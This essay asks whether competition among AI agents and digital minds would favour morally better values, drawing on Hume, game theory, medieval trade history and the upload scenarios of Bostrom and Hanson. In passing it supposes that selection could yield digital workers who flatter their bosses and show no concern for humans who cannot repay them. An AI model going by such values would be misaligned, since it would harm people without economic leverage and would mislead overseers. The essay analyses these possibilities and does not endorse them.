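# Would the values that win among AI agents still be the morally better ones?

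## What would it mean for winning values and better values to coincide?

Moral progress is change for the better in what people value and in how they treat one another. The usual examples from the last few centuries are the abolition of slavery, the spread of civil rights and the growth of democracy. People disagree about what caused these changes. In economic explanations, trust, respect for rules and impartiality (giving equal weight to everyone's interests, whatever their relation to oneself) made it possible to trade and work with strangers. People and societies with those values prospered, and others copied them or fell behind. If that is right, better values won partly because they helped people and societies prosper.

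Would morally better values still help agents succeed if those agents were very unlike humans? Developers can do things with an AI agent (a program that pursues goals with little supervision) that nobody has ever been able to do with a person: copy it, read its code, keep a complete record of what it does and, at least in principle, combine it with another agent. Many of these things would also be possible with a company or public body run by such agents.

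### The argument

The worry about AI agents rests on four premises.

1. Some values spread among humans because they helped the people and societies that held them to succeed.
2. Many of those values, though not all, were also morally better than the ones they displaced.
3. That overlap depended on facts about humans: nobody can see into another person's mind, each person has one body, everyone dies, and everyone needs partners of roughly similar strength.
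4. AI agents may lack some or all of these features.

The human record alone gives no assurance that better values will win among AI agents, but it doesn't show that they will lose either.

The first premise is old. In *Of Justice* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume described rules of fair dealing that begin inside a family, extend to several families once they unite, and widen again when separate societies find it useful to deal with each other. On this view, people keep promises because doing so secures the trust that everyone's interests depend on. History may or may not bear Hume out, and there are rival explanations. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) lists three for the recent spread of liberal values. The spread may have been luck, which a different outcome of the Second World War or the Cold War would have stopped. Liberal values may have suited industrial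 economies. Or countries may have conformed to one another to reduce the risk of war and make trade easier. Only the last two explanations support the premise, and Forethought argues that none of the three gives a reason to expect the trend to continue once AI has made human labor economically worthless.

The second premise includes the words "though not all" because of an objection from the philosopher Allen Buchanan. Buchanan (2020), in *Précis*, writes that over roughly three hundred years some societies came to accept that all persons have the same basic moral status and that at least some animals matter in their own right. Wider cooperation cannot explain the concern for animals, since animals will never be partners in a cooperative scheme with humans. Nor can it explain the belief that people have rights simply as persons, whether or not they can contribute anything. Buchanan's explanation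 is that humans became so successful at reshaping their surroundings that they were free to adopt a morality that did nothing for their survival. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, call this wider morality a luxury good, likely to be widespread and stable only in highly favorable conditions. If they are right, some of the most admirable human values spread because competition was weak, not because they gave anyone a competitive advantage, and tightly competing AI agents might never have such conditions.

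Two of Hume's cases support the third premise. Hume thought that the rules of justice depend entirely on the condition people are in, and tested the idea by changing that condition. In one case, rational creatures live among humans but are far too weak to resist them or make their resentment felt. Hume wrote that humans ought to treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice, because justice would serve no purpose for the stronger side. Hume thought humans actually stand in this position toward animals, and added that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves in the same position toward Native Americans and had abandoned both justice and humanity in dealing with them. In the other case, every person is "a second self to another" and cares as much for the other's interests as for their own, so nobody needs property or promises. Families come close to this, and copies of a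 single program might come closer, though only toward each other.

Two centuries later, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar argument about law in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He starts from the premise that most people want to survive. Given that aim, certain plain facts give them a reason to have certain rules. Humans can easily hurt one another, so they need a rule against killing; a species with thick enough shells would lose one obvious reason to have it. Humans are also roughly equal. No one is strong enough to dominate the rest alone for long, because "Even the strongest must sleep at times", so everyone can gain from mutual restraint. Hart insisted that human vulnerability is not a necessary truth and might one day change. An AI agent running on ten thousand machines at once does not sleep, so the need for sleep would not limit its ability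 to dominate others.

Some of the human facts in the third premise made good conduct advantageous, though, and others got in its way, so losing them would not necessarily break the link between success and goodness. For example, lying is possible only because people can't see into each other's minds. If agents could check each other's intentions directly, honesty might bring them more success than it has ever brought people, and the link would grow stronger. But people also build good reputations because others can't see their intentions, and a habit of honesty that requires sacrifice may lose its value as a signal once anyone can see an agent's intentions.

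The link between winning values and better values could also weaken. By Hume's reasoning, large gaps in strength between agents would weaken it. So would the loss of a mechanism that Forethought stresses. Slaves, women and workers won much of their improved treatment by protesting, striking and persuading, but designers could build digital minds that never complain about servitude. The link could also hold, if agents of any kind gain more from working with others than from exploiting them. The four premises don't determine which of these outcomes would occur.

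### What counts as winning, and what counts as better

A value is success-conferring in a given environment if its holders gain or keep more resources, power or copies there than those who lack it. The same value can therefore confer success in one environment and not in another. Hume imagined a virtuous person who falls among ruffians, far from any law, and has no choice but to grab whatever sword is at hand and protect himself. Scrupulous fairness does not confer success there, though it may in a market town with a court.

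"Morally better" is harder to define, because philosophers disagree about whether moral claims are true at all and about what would make them true. The question here can be asked without settling that metaethical dispute, by comparing values on three standards. Honest dealing means keeping promises and not deceiving others, even when a lie would go unnoticed. Equal concern for strangers means giving people's interests the same weight whatever their family, nation or group. Concern for those who cannot repay covers animals, future people and anyone too weak or too poor to offer something in return. A value is morally better than a rival if it does better on these standards. If it does better on one and worse on another, no formula can combine the results, and it is more useful to report both.

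The yardsticks may simply favor whichever values won. Forethought raises a version of this worry, noting that people today are products of the process that made modern values, so it is no surprise that they approve of the result. The worry has some force against any standard a modern person might choose, but less against the third yardstick, because modern societies often do badly on it. Factory farming, for example, did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it involved the slaughter of more than 70 billion land animals, by Forethought's figures.

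Winning values and better values coincide when the values that help AI agents succeed are also the morally better ones. The overlap can be partial. In some environments, honest dealing might greatly help an agent succeed while concern for the helpless only hurts its chances.

### Acting well and caring about it

Suppose two merchants each return an overpayment, one because customers tell others how they were treated and the other because the money belongs to someone else. As long as customers do talk, the merchants behave the same way and earn the same amount, so neither outcompetes the other. But if the customer is a traveler who will never come back and knows nobody in town, only the second merchant still has a reason to return the money.

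So the winning values can produce good behavior without being good motives. Good behavior wins out as long as agents who act well do better than agents who act badly. For good motives to win out too, agents who care about acting well must also do better than those who act well only because they calculate that it benefits them. This difference in motive can't be seen while conditions stay the same, but it matters a great deal when they change.

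Winning values and better values have probably stayed closer together among humans than you would expect from pure calculation. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *AI and Evolution* quotes an explanation from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Natural selection shaped psychological mechanisms, and "The output of an adaptation need not be adaptive." Suppose sympathy evolved because it helped people get along with neighbors who could return a favor. People still feel it for a stranger's child or an injured dog, though this brings no benefit in return. Such spillover may account for part of what humans achieve on the third yardstick. An agent that could recalculate its interests at every step might treat its trading partners impeccably but show no concern for anyone who could not benefit it.

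Good motives also differ from one another. Forethought contrasts a person who wants to help the poor, and would keep doing so even after learning that something else was better, with a person who wants to do whatever is best and would change course. The first person's motive is decent, but it was formed for a familiar world and may offer little guidance about beings nobody has met.

### The helping game

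A simple game shows exactly how success and goodness can conflict. Two players meet once. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. The table lists the first player's result first.

| | Second player helps | Second player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First player helps | 2 and 2 | -1 and 3 |
| First player refuses | 3 and -1 | 0 and 0 |

Game theorists write these payoffs more generally, with *b* for the benefit and *c* for the cost. Each player gets *b* − *c* when both help and 0 when neither does. When only one helps, the helper gets −*c* and the other gets *b*. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* uses the name "helping game", and according to *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *b* > *c* > 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by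 refusing to cooperate (defecting) whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

Defecting yields 3 rather than 2 if the other player helps, and 0 rather than -1 if the other player defects. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, which is the amount a player gives up by helping.

When many players are paired at random and a share *x* of them always help, a helper earns 3*x* − 1 on average and a defector earns 3*x*. The defector earns 1 more at every value of *x*, so a player always benefits by switching from helping to defecting. But the population's average payoff is 2*x*, which falls from 2 toward 0 as defectors spread.

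How fast this happens depends on how a strategy's success changes its share of the population. Under a standard rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), a strategy's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its success and divided by the population's average success. If every player starts with 10 points and one player in a hundred is a defector at first, defectors make up half the population after about 55 generations, and only one player in a hundred still helps after about 100.

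This pattern does not require genes. It also appears if each player compares results with another player picked at random and, when the other did better, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. Selection in this broad sense is change in a population that happens because some variants are kept or copied more than others, and it can act on habits, business practices or software.

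The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price gave the idea of a strategy that resists such takeovers wide currency in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Write E(S, T) for what a player using strategy S earns against a player using T. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, one of two things is true:

- E(S, S) > E(T, S), so that the newcomer does worse than the residents against the residents; or
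- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T), so that the newcomer does equally well against residents but worse when newcomers meet each other.

Defection is the only stable strategy in the one-round game. It meets the first condition, because a helper among defectors earns -1 while a defector earns 0. Unconditional helping is not stable, because a defector among helpers earns 3 while a helper earns 2.

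Stability in this sense does not show that something is good or predict what will happen. Under the standard rule, a population of pure helpers stays that way forever if no defector appears. The outcome also depends on who meets whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations of a prisoner's dilemma in which players on a grid met only their neighbors. Everyone soon defected when exploiting a cooperator earned 2.8 and cooperating with one earned 1.1, but cooperators and defectors continued to coexist when exploitation earned only 1.2.

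People do help each other, but any coincidence between success and goodness must come from something the bare game leaves out, such as meeting again, hearing what others did, or choosing one's partners. Success is harder to reconcile with the third yardstick than with most others. If the recipient can't help back, the helper ends on -1 however often the two meet, and only a reward from somebody else could make up the loss.

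AI agents would interact under different conditions than humans do, and four differences matter most. In the last row, "merging" means replacing two or more agents with one that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals.

| Feature of AI agents | Human condition it removes |
|---|---|
| Complete records of past conduct | People forget, and many dealings leave no witness |
| Code that other agents can read | Minds are opaque, so others must guess at intentions |
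| Copying | Each person has one body and one life, which limits how far one can outgrow the rest |
| Merging | People remain separate, with separate interests, and must bargain and keep promises |

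## Did trust, impartiality and rule-following win among humans because they paid?

In the helping game, a player always gains by refusing to help, so honest dealing could spread only where something outside the single round rewarded it. Trade is usually proposed as the source of that reward. A merchant with goods in a distant port has to rely on people who could rob him, and merchants who can rely on each other take on business that suspicious rivals must turn down. For trade to explain the spread of honesty, trading peoples must be honest, their honesty must have brought them business, and that success must have helped honesty spread. Evidence that they are honest would establish only the first of these.

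### Trust among the Maghribi traders

The most closely studied case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They left letters and accounts in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, whose congregation kept any paper that might mention God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents about known traders, mostly letters between merchants and the agents who sold their goods overseas. A merchant could not see what price his goods fetched, so an agent could lie about it or disappear with the money.

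Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the traders solved this problem by sharing news about one another. The threat of not being hired again works even if nobody cares about justice. Suppose every merchant expects the others not to hire an agent who has cheated. That agent then has little future income to lose, so he is more likely to cheat again than an agent with a clean record, and each merchant does better to hire someone else. Greif (2012) points out in *The Maghribi traders* that this is true even if the cheat was by nature no worse than any other agent. The threat weakens if replacing an agent is expensive or if news spreads poorly.

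Some of the letters fit this account well. Someone accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling a fellow Maghribi's money. Abūn wrote to a former associate that the associate was now ashamed to receive his letters, and complained elsewhere that nobody in those lands would go into business with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, concluded that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or widening his circle of associates. The traders punished people for having a bad reputation, whether or not they had cheated.

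The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reject Greif's account. They argue that no letter shows a boycott by the whole group and that the Maghribis relied on both reputation and lawsuits, much as European merchants did. They think Abūn's accuser spoke in a court of law, but Greif answers that the original word, *majlis*, means any place where people gather. Greif also counts only four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim courts, in the works his critics cite. But the traders didn't deposit their papers systematically, so the scarcity of recorded lawsuits proves little. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif says his critics called the courts the main means of enforcement in 2008 but by 2012 held that the evidence was too thin to say how much the courts mattered. Goldberg describes merchants who used both gossip and law to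 manage their agents.

On either view, a trader known to cheat could expect to suffer for it, so honest dealing paid. It's harder to tell why any particular trader was honest. Khallūf ben Mūsā, in Palermo, sold an associate's pepper at a low price and later sold his own for more. He shared the gain with him, though no law required it and he already planned to do less business with the man. Greif thinks Khallūf was protecting his reputation with everyone else, and Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to end the partnership smoothly. He may also have thought sharing was fair.

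This trust also had limits, because it depended on gossip within one circle of traders, where a cheat would lose future work. Greif contrasts the Maghribis with the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa, who relied more on courts and on each merchant's own dealings with an agent. He argues that European arrangements like these helped create markets in which strangers could trade.

### Rules at the Champagne fairs

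The Champagne fairs were the hub of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Flemish cloth sellers met Italian spice merchants they might never see again. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how such people could trade honestly if no state enforced their contracts. They based their answer on the law merchant, commercial rules that merchants are supposed to have developed themselves, with private judges to apply them.

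In each round of their model, traders get a partner they have never met before. An honest deal earns each side 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner takes a loss. If traders know nothing about a partner's past, everyone cheats. The model then adds a judge who keeps records but has no police, and each deal goes through six steps.

1. Each trader may pay a fee, *Q*, to ask the judge whether the partner has failed to pay an earlier judgment.
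2. The two traders deal honestly or cheat.
3. A victim who asked the judge in step 1 may now complain, at a cost of *C*.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge awards damages of *J*.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs him *f*(*J*), which may be more than *J* because moving wealth over long distances is wasteful.
6. The judge records any refusal, and from then on nobody who asks about this trader will deal honestly with him.

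Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a trader gives to the next round relative to the present one. It is close to 1 if people trade often. Honest trade can then sustain itself when

(1 − *Q*) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and *f*(*C*).

The left side is the value of all future honest trade. It must be at least the cost of paying damages, or a cheat would refuse to pay. Damages must cost the cheat at least the extra α − 1 he gained, and must at least cover the victim's cost of complaining.

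In one of the paper's examples, the system keeps traders honest even though cheating earns seven times as much as honesty. Asking the judge costs a third of an honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost on the way. With δ at 0.9, future trade is worth 2/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 6. This equals the extra gain from cheating, so traders have just enough reason to stay honest. The helping game is far less demanding. If asking and complaining were free in it, players would stay honest as long as the next round counted at least a third as much as the present one.

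The design cleverly lets only traders who have checked their partner complain, which gives each trader a selfish reason to check. Without that rule, no one would want to bear the cost of checking alone. Yet everyone benefits when traders check, because otherwise nobody would know whom to punish.

The model shows that rules could hold without a state, but the Champagne fairs are not an example of this. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that the supposedly private judges were officials appointed by the counts of Champagne. By the 1260s these fair-wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people, and merchants could appeal their decisions to higher courts. Town and church courts competed with them for cases. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, also notes that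 some researchers doubt the law merchant ever existed as a legal code.

The Champagne fairs are still evidence that impartial rules paid, though the main beneficiary was a ruler. The fairs brought the counts of Champagne a large income, and the counts knew that it depended on protecting merchants. When a French nobleman robbed moneychangers on their way to a fair in 1148, Count Thibault II demanded compensation for an injury "which tends to nothing less than the ruin of my fairs". In the 1240s a later count threatened to ban every merchant from Piacenza after Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed Italian traders in Italy.

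After France annexed Champagne in 1285, the policy toward foreign merchants changed. In January 1297 royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods for the king's benefit. The crown also made Italian merchants pay repeatedly for permission to keep trading, and from 1303 it banned exports of wool and undyed cloth. By about 1315 the fairs were in serious decline. Edwards and Ogilvie consider other causes, such as cheaper sea transport, and find that their timing doesn't fit. So the fairs flourished while their rulers protected foreign merchants, then declined once the crown began robbing them. This comparison is unusually close to an experiment for medieval history, but it's a single case.

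### Fair treatment of strangers

A count could protect foreign merchants without caring about them. It is less obvious why trade would make people impartial. One explanation is that people who deal with strangers every day do better if they make a habit of treating them fairly, and the habit eventually becomes a value.

Experiments in small-scale societies give this idea some support. Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, had people in 15 populations divide money with anonymous partners, and measured involvement in markets by the share of calories a household bought. This work and a similar project together covered 24 societies from Siberia to New Guinea. According to the review *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, people in the more market-integrated societies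 tended to split the money more evenly. The pattern did not depend on income, wealth, education or community size, and it appeared even when nobody could punish a stingy offer.

Fair-minded people moving to places with markets is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the link between markets and fairness. The same review cites a study of 57 communities in Ethiopia where customary land rights tie people to their land, and market involvement went with fairer treatment of strangers there too. In Greenland, researchers ran rule-breaking experiments with 543 people in 13 villages and compared people within the same village. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), people who took part in markets behaved better toward anonymous others and applied the same standard to everyone, while the rest favored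 their fellow villagers.

Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, looked for the same link in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. He measured market exposure by counting ideas related to trade and money in each society's traditional tales. He measured moral universalism by comparing how often the tales involved justice, fairness and tolerance with how often they involved family, homeland and obedience. Societies one standard deviation higher in market exposure were 0.40 standard deviations higher in universalism and 0.41 higher in trust. The link also held among neighboring societies less than 100 kilometers apart. Education was associated with less universalism, so the market measure is probably not just a proxy for modernization.

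However, the link between markets and universalism is weak. Their partial correlation is 0.22, so markets account for only about 5 percent of the variation in universalism left after basic controls. Word counts also don't show whether a tale praises a fair merchant or mocks him. To test whether markets change values or the other way round, Enke used differences in trade that came from old trade routes and local ecology, but he calls the resulting evidence that markets change values tentative.

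Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, argue that the medieval Western Church broke up Europe's clans by banning marriage between cousins, eventually as far as sixth cousins, and by ending polygamy and legal adoption. With weaker family networks, they argue, people had to cooperate with outsiders. They collected 24 psychological measures and tested the theory across countries, across 440 European regions, and among the adult children of immigrants. Across countries, the number of centuries under the Western Church correlated at 0.63 with a scale combining 17 measures of individualism, nonconformity, and trust and fairness toward strangers. They grant that they can't firmly establish cause and effect without a decisive natural experiment.

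*WEIRD People and The Western Church*, by Passmore and Watts, shows how much that caution matters. Neighboring countries share ancestors, languages and customs, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. Passmore and Watts first reproduced the original result, that each extra century under the Church lowered a country's score for the strength of its kin-based institutions by 0.23 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.06 when they used a family tree of languages to account for shared ancestry. They also note that the original measure counted only the years in which a country's leaders had imposed the Church's marriage rules, and leaders may have been readier to do so where clans were already weak. Their language tree is coarse, and they tested whether the Church affected kinship, not whether kinship affected trust. Kinship may still affect trust even if the Church had little effect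 on kinship.

None of this work shows directly that impartial people prospered because they were impartial. *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), Harvard University's account of the kinship study, reports that trust in strangers is associated with innovation, wealth and faster growth, but that nobody yet knows the direction of cause. In it, Jonathan Beauchamp, one of the researchers, says that weak kinship is not better, since close families provide a financial safety net. If so, a society could come to show more equal concern for strangers while giving less care to relatives who are too old or sick to return it.

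### War as the selecting force

The scientist Peter Turchin argues that cooperation spread through war rather than trade. In his account, large cooperative groups defeated uncooperative ones, and the losers died, fled or adopted the winners' institutions.

The helping game shows how this could work. If one group has 80 percent helpers and another of equal size has 20 percent, members of the first earn 1.6 points on average and members of the second earn 0.4. Inside each group, those who refuse to help still earn more than those who help. But if the richer group conquers the poorer one and settles its land, the share of helpers in the whole population rises from 50 percent to nearly 80. Helping can keep spreading as long as conquests happen often enough to offset the decline of helpers inside each group.

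War and trade would favor different values. A trader gains from being fair to anyone who might buy, while a warring group gains from loyalty among its own members and often from cruelty to everyone else. War may still extend moral concern to more people, because an empire that treats conquered people as full members can field more soldiers, but that concern does not reach people outside the empire.

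Force has spread values that most people now approve of. Forethought notes that many countries gave up trading and owning slaves under British pressure, and that Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after the Second World War. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. But trade may have contributed too, since Britain and the United States owed much of their power to commerce. War also can't explain the values of the Maghribi traders, who had no army.

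### Where success and goodness parted

Slavery made many people rich. When the British Parliament abolished it in most of the empire in 1833, it granted the owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. The size of that payment suggests that slavery was still profitable. A planter could also work people to death while being scrupulously honest with his bankers and buyers, since that honesty was in his interest. He might have done well by the first measure, as long as nobody counted the enslaved among those he dealt with.

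Conquest could also benefit rulers, even where it destroyed trade. The French kings who ruined the Champagne fairs were fighting Flanders for territory, and by 1312 they had taken two of its great towns and most of French-speaking Flanders.

Factory farming is the largest case today. Factory farms compete by treating animals worse, and the animals can't leave for a farm that treats them better. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought.

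Selection may have favored fair dealing with useful partners and done nothing for the powerless, which would fit both these cases and the successes of trade. Enke, reviewing research on why some groups are more universalist than others, describes an emerging consensus that the differences are partly "economically functional", because morality evolved to support cooperation in production. On this reading, fairness should extend only to people who have something to offer or can retaliate. The merchants at the fairs had something to offer. Enslaved people also had plenty to offer, but their owners could take it by force, so being useful was not enough without the power to refuse.

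Some of the evidence doesn't fit the idea that these values won because they were profitable. People in the bargaining experiments gave fair shares to anonymous partners who could neither repay nor punish them. They had presumably learned the habit with real customers and kept it when they had nothing to gain. British pressure against slavery abroad is even harder to explain. Many of the campaigners wanted to end slavery because it was wrong, and the people they meant to help could do nothing for them in return. Britain also had some commercial motive, since foreign planters who used slaves could undersell its colonies once those had given slavery up. So concern for the powerless did sometimes win, because people kept habits they had learned elsewhere or because campaigners had a powerful state behind them. But the record has no case in which that concern spread because it made the people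 who held it richer.

### When human labor loses its value

In Forethought's essay, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill think the economic explanation of moral progress gives little comfort even if it is true. They cite the World Values Survey, which finds that societies tend to move from traditional to secular values as they industrialize, and then toward self-expression as they come to rely on knowledge work. If this happened because such economies do better when people can choose their work, study what they like and deal with strangers under common rules, then governments and employers had a selfish reason to let people live that way. That reason would disappear if AI did the work better and more cheaply.

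A defender of the trend could reply that values often outlast the conditions that produced them. In the kinship study, the adult children of immigrants still resembled the populations their parents had come from, though they had grown up in another country. But a value that survives out of habit is no longer winning, and if it puts its holders at any disadvantage, competitors without it will gain on them with every generation, as defectors do in the helping game. Among AI agents this could happen quickly, because a generation of software could be very short.

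The objection also applies more strongly to some values than to others. It is about the bargaining position of people whose work nobody needs, and it doesn't weaken the reasons two AI agents might have to deal honestly with each other. Greif's mechanism requires only that an agent has future business to lose and that others hear when it cheats. AI agents could meet both conditions and trade with one another as carefully as the Maghribis did. But humans with nothing left to sell and no power to refuse would then have to depend on the kind of concern that trade has done least to spread.

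## What do Bostrom and Hanson expect competition among digital minds to favor?

Long before useful AI agents existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson asked how competition would affect digital minds. Both began with uploads, which are working computer models of human brains. An upload would think and act like the person it came from, but anyone with spare hardware could copy it, and the copy could start work at once without a childhood or an education. Both expect selection to change values quickly in a world of uploads. Bostrom thinks this selection might remove everything that makes life worth living, while Hanson thinks most minds in that world would be glad to exist.

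### Why past progress is weak evidence

Evolution has produced consciousness, language and science, and the last few centuries have brought longer and richer lives. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) uses the term "Panglossian view" for the belief that this record gives good grounds for expecting further progress.

He objects that the record may be luck and that observers can't easily tell. If life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, anyone able to ask the question would live on one of the others and could look back on a long run of success. They would see the same thing if success had been nearly certain, so what they see can't settle which is true. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. It weakens arguments from the survival of life more than arguments from the history of trade, because people would still be around to notice if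 cheats had always driven out honest merchants.

Bostrom relies more on a different objection, that the conditions behind past progress may not last. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would probably spend his time donating to sperm banks. Few men do, because evolution gave people desires for sex, company and children, and birth control has since separated those desires from reproduction. Human preferences are therefore out of equilibrium with the modern world. Average incomes have risen for two centuries because economies grew faster than populations. Populations grew slowly because people wanted small families and children took about fifteen years to mature.

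Neither brake would work on uploads. Bostrom thinks their numbers could double in days. At one doubling a week, a single upload would have more than a billion copies after 30 weeks. No economy could grow that fast, and a government that promised every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. If Buchanan and Powell are right that concern for those who can't give anything back is a luxury good, it could not last under these conditions.

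### Bostrom's two scenarios

In Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" scenario, some people upload their minds and make many copies. Researchers then learn to separate out parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and the standard spreads. Uploads begin to rent abilities they used to have themselves. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts saves money by renting a few minutes from a specialist. Later it also rents language and even the management of its own life. Uploads that insist on keeping all their faculties lose ground to the rest. The result might be a rich and intricate economy containing nobody whose welfare matters.

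Bostrom worries that these particular machines might not be conscious, though he doesn't object to minds made of silicon. The scenario also assumes that a whole, human-like mind is not the most efficient bundle of abilities. Bostrom grants that it might be, and argues only that nobody has good reason to be confident that it is. Honest dealing could survive among the modules, since one that broke its contracts would lose customers. But no one with interests would be left, so equal concern for strangers and concern for the helpless would no longer apply to anyone.

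In Bostrom's other scenario, "all work and no fun", minds stay conscious but stop doing anything for its own sake. Humor, friendship, art and sport all helped our ancestors in some way. If success came instead from repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output, selection would favor minds that did nothing else. These minds would have no time to help a stranger in trouble unless helping brought in business, so the threat is mostly to those who cannot repay help.

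Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as ways of showing off, like the peacock's tail. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need, and auditors might be able to check an agent's abilities directly, using fewer resources. Some displays, such as gang violence, wouldn't be worth keeping anyway.

Ten years later, Bostrom considered how digital workers would feel, in a passage of his book *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2014). He points out that owners could adjust a worker's mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and would choose whatever mood earned them the most. If that turned out to be joyful eagerness, the result could be close to paradise. But cheerful workers might waste energy on fanciful ideas, and workers anxiously fixated on avoiding mistakes might earn more. Bostrom says nobody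 knows which mood would be most profitable. Making workers happier than profit required would cost their owner money, just as giving hens more room costs a farmer money.

The same chapter says pleasure and pain might disappear if another system of motivation worked better in advanced machines. Bostrom calls a society of economic miracles with nobody there to benefit "A Disneyland with no children," a phrase the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom also expected employers to copy digital minds for short jobs and then switch the copies off, and he thought selection might produce minds that liked living much as slaves do.

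### How copying drives down wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) explains the economics of copying by imagining an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether she has copies. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees as long as the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy could borrow the money for its own hardware and pay it back. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so she keeps agreeing until wages for contract lawyers fall to the lowest level she would accept for a copy. Even if most uploads refuse, the willing ones can fill the whole profession, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. A large fraction of all contract lawyers might then be copies of one person.

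Hanson later gave Gizmodo a rule for where the wage in each type of job would settle:

wage = cost of hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + a small premium

The premium is the amount needed to get two productive uploads to compete for the work. Suppose hardware for one career costs $10,000, training the original costs $1 million, and the premium is negligible. With 100 copies, each must earn $20,000 over its career to cover both costs. With a million copies, each needs only $10,001. Talented workers no longer earn high wages, because the best lawyer is as easy to copy as the worst.

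Suppose one lineage (all the copies descended from one digital agent) produces 2 percent more than another on the same hardware. Competition among the more productive lineage's copies pushes the price of their work down until they just cover their costs. At that price the other lineage earns about 98 cents for every dollar it spends on hardware, so it has to borrow, find different work or shut copies down. A lineage that was as productive as the first but gave 2 percent of its time to strangers who could never repay it would be in the same position.

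The competitive pressure might be weaker in practice. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book-length version of the scenario in which he calls uploads "ems", Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware. That leaves some room for generosity. But if two lineages can both cover their costs, and one grows 2 percent more than the other in each round of copying, its relative size doubles after 35 rounds and is about a thousand times greater after 350. Hanson thinks the em economy might double every few weeks, so 350 rounds could take just a few decades.

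Hanson assumed that ems would arrive while other kinds of AI were still less than halfway to human abilities. Instead, AI systems now do a great deal of skilled work, and nobody has emulated a human brain. The wage argument still holds, because it requires only a capable worker that people can copy cheaply. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar result for humans who compete with AI. It puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, though people could still live well on other income. Hanson's reassurance applies less easily to AI, because it rests on the human origin of ems, whose feelings and habits would be close to ours.

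### The workers who survive

Hanson expects investors to speed up the change in values by seeking out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the likeliest to repay a loan. After many rounds of copying, selection would favor whatever values gave a lineage the highest long-term financial return. Lineages too shy to copy themselves would shrink, while those that copied wildly for the company would multiply for a while and then run short of money. Spending on "frills" would disappear unless it made workers more productive. Raising children would also disappear, since a copied adult costs less and can start work immediately. Selection would also favor minds that took the end of a copy lightly, as a person might shrug off forgetting a party after drinking too much.

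In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects a thousand lineages to earn most of the wages, with members about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medalists and heads of state. They would work perhaps twelve hours a day by their own clocks and tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, married and religious. Hanson expects their poverty to move them back toward the values of farming societies, with more respect for honor, hierarchy and work and less for sharing, leisure and variety. That would reverse much of the shift toward self-expression that the World Values Survey finds in rich countries.

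Honest dealing does fairly well in this world. Most ems are old in subjective years, and Hanson expects older minds to lie less and commit fewer crimes. Each lineage is also liable as a unit, so a copy that cheats hurts all its relatives. But ems flatter their bosses more and criticize them less. Equal concern for strangers does worse than honesty. Ems trust their own lineage more than people trust an identical twin, and big lineages discriminate against rare ones. Hanson thinks nepotism would be serious enough to need strong policies against it. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes even stronger loyalty among copies.

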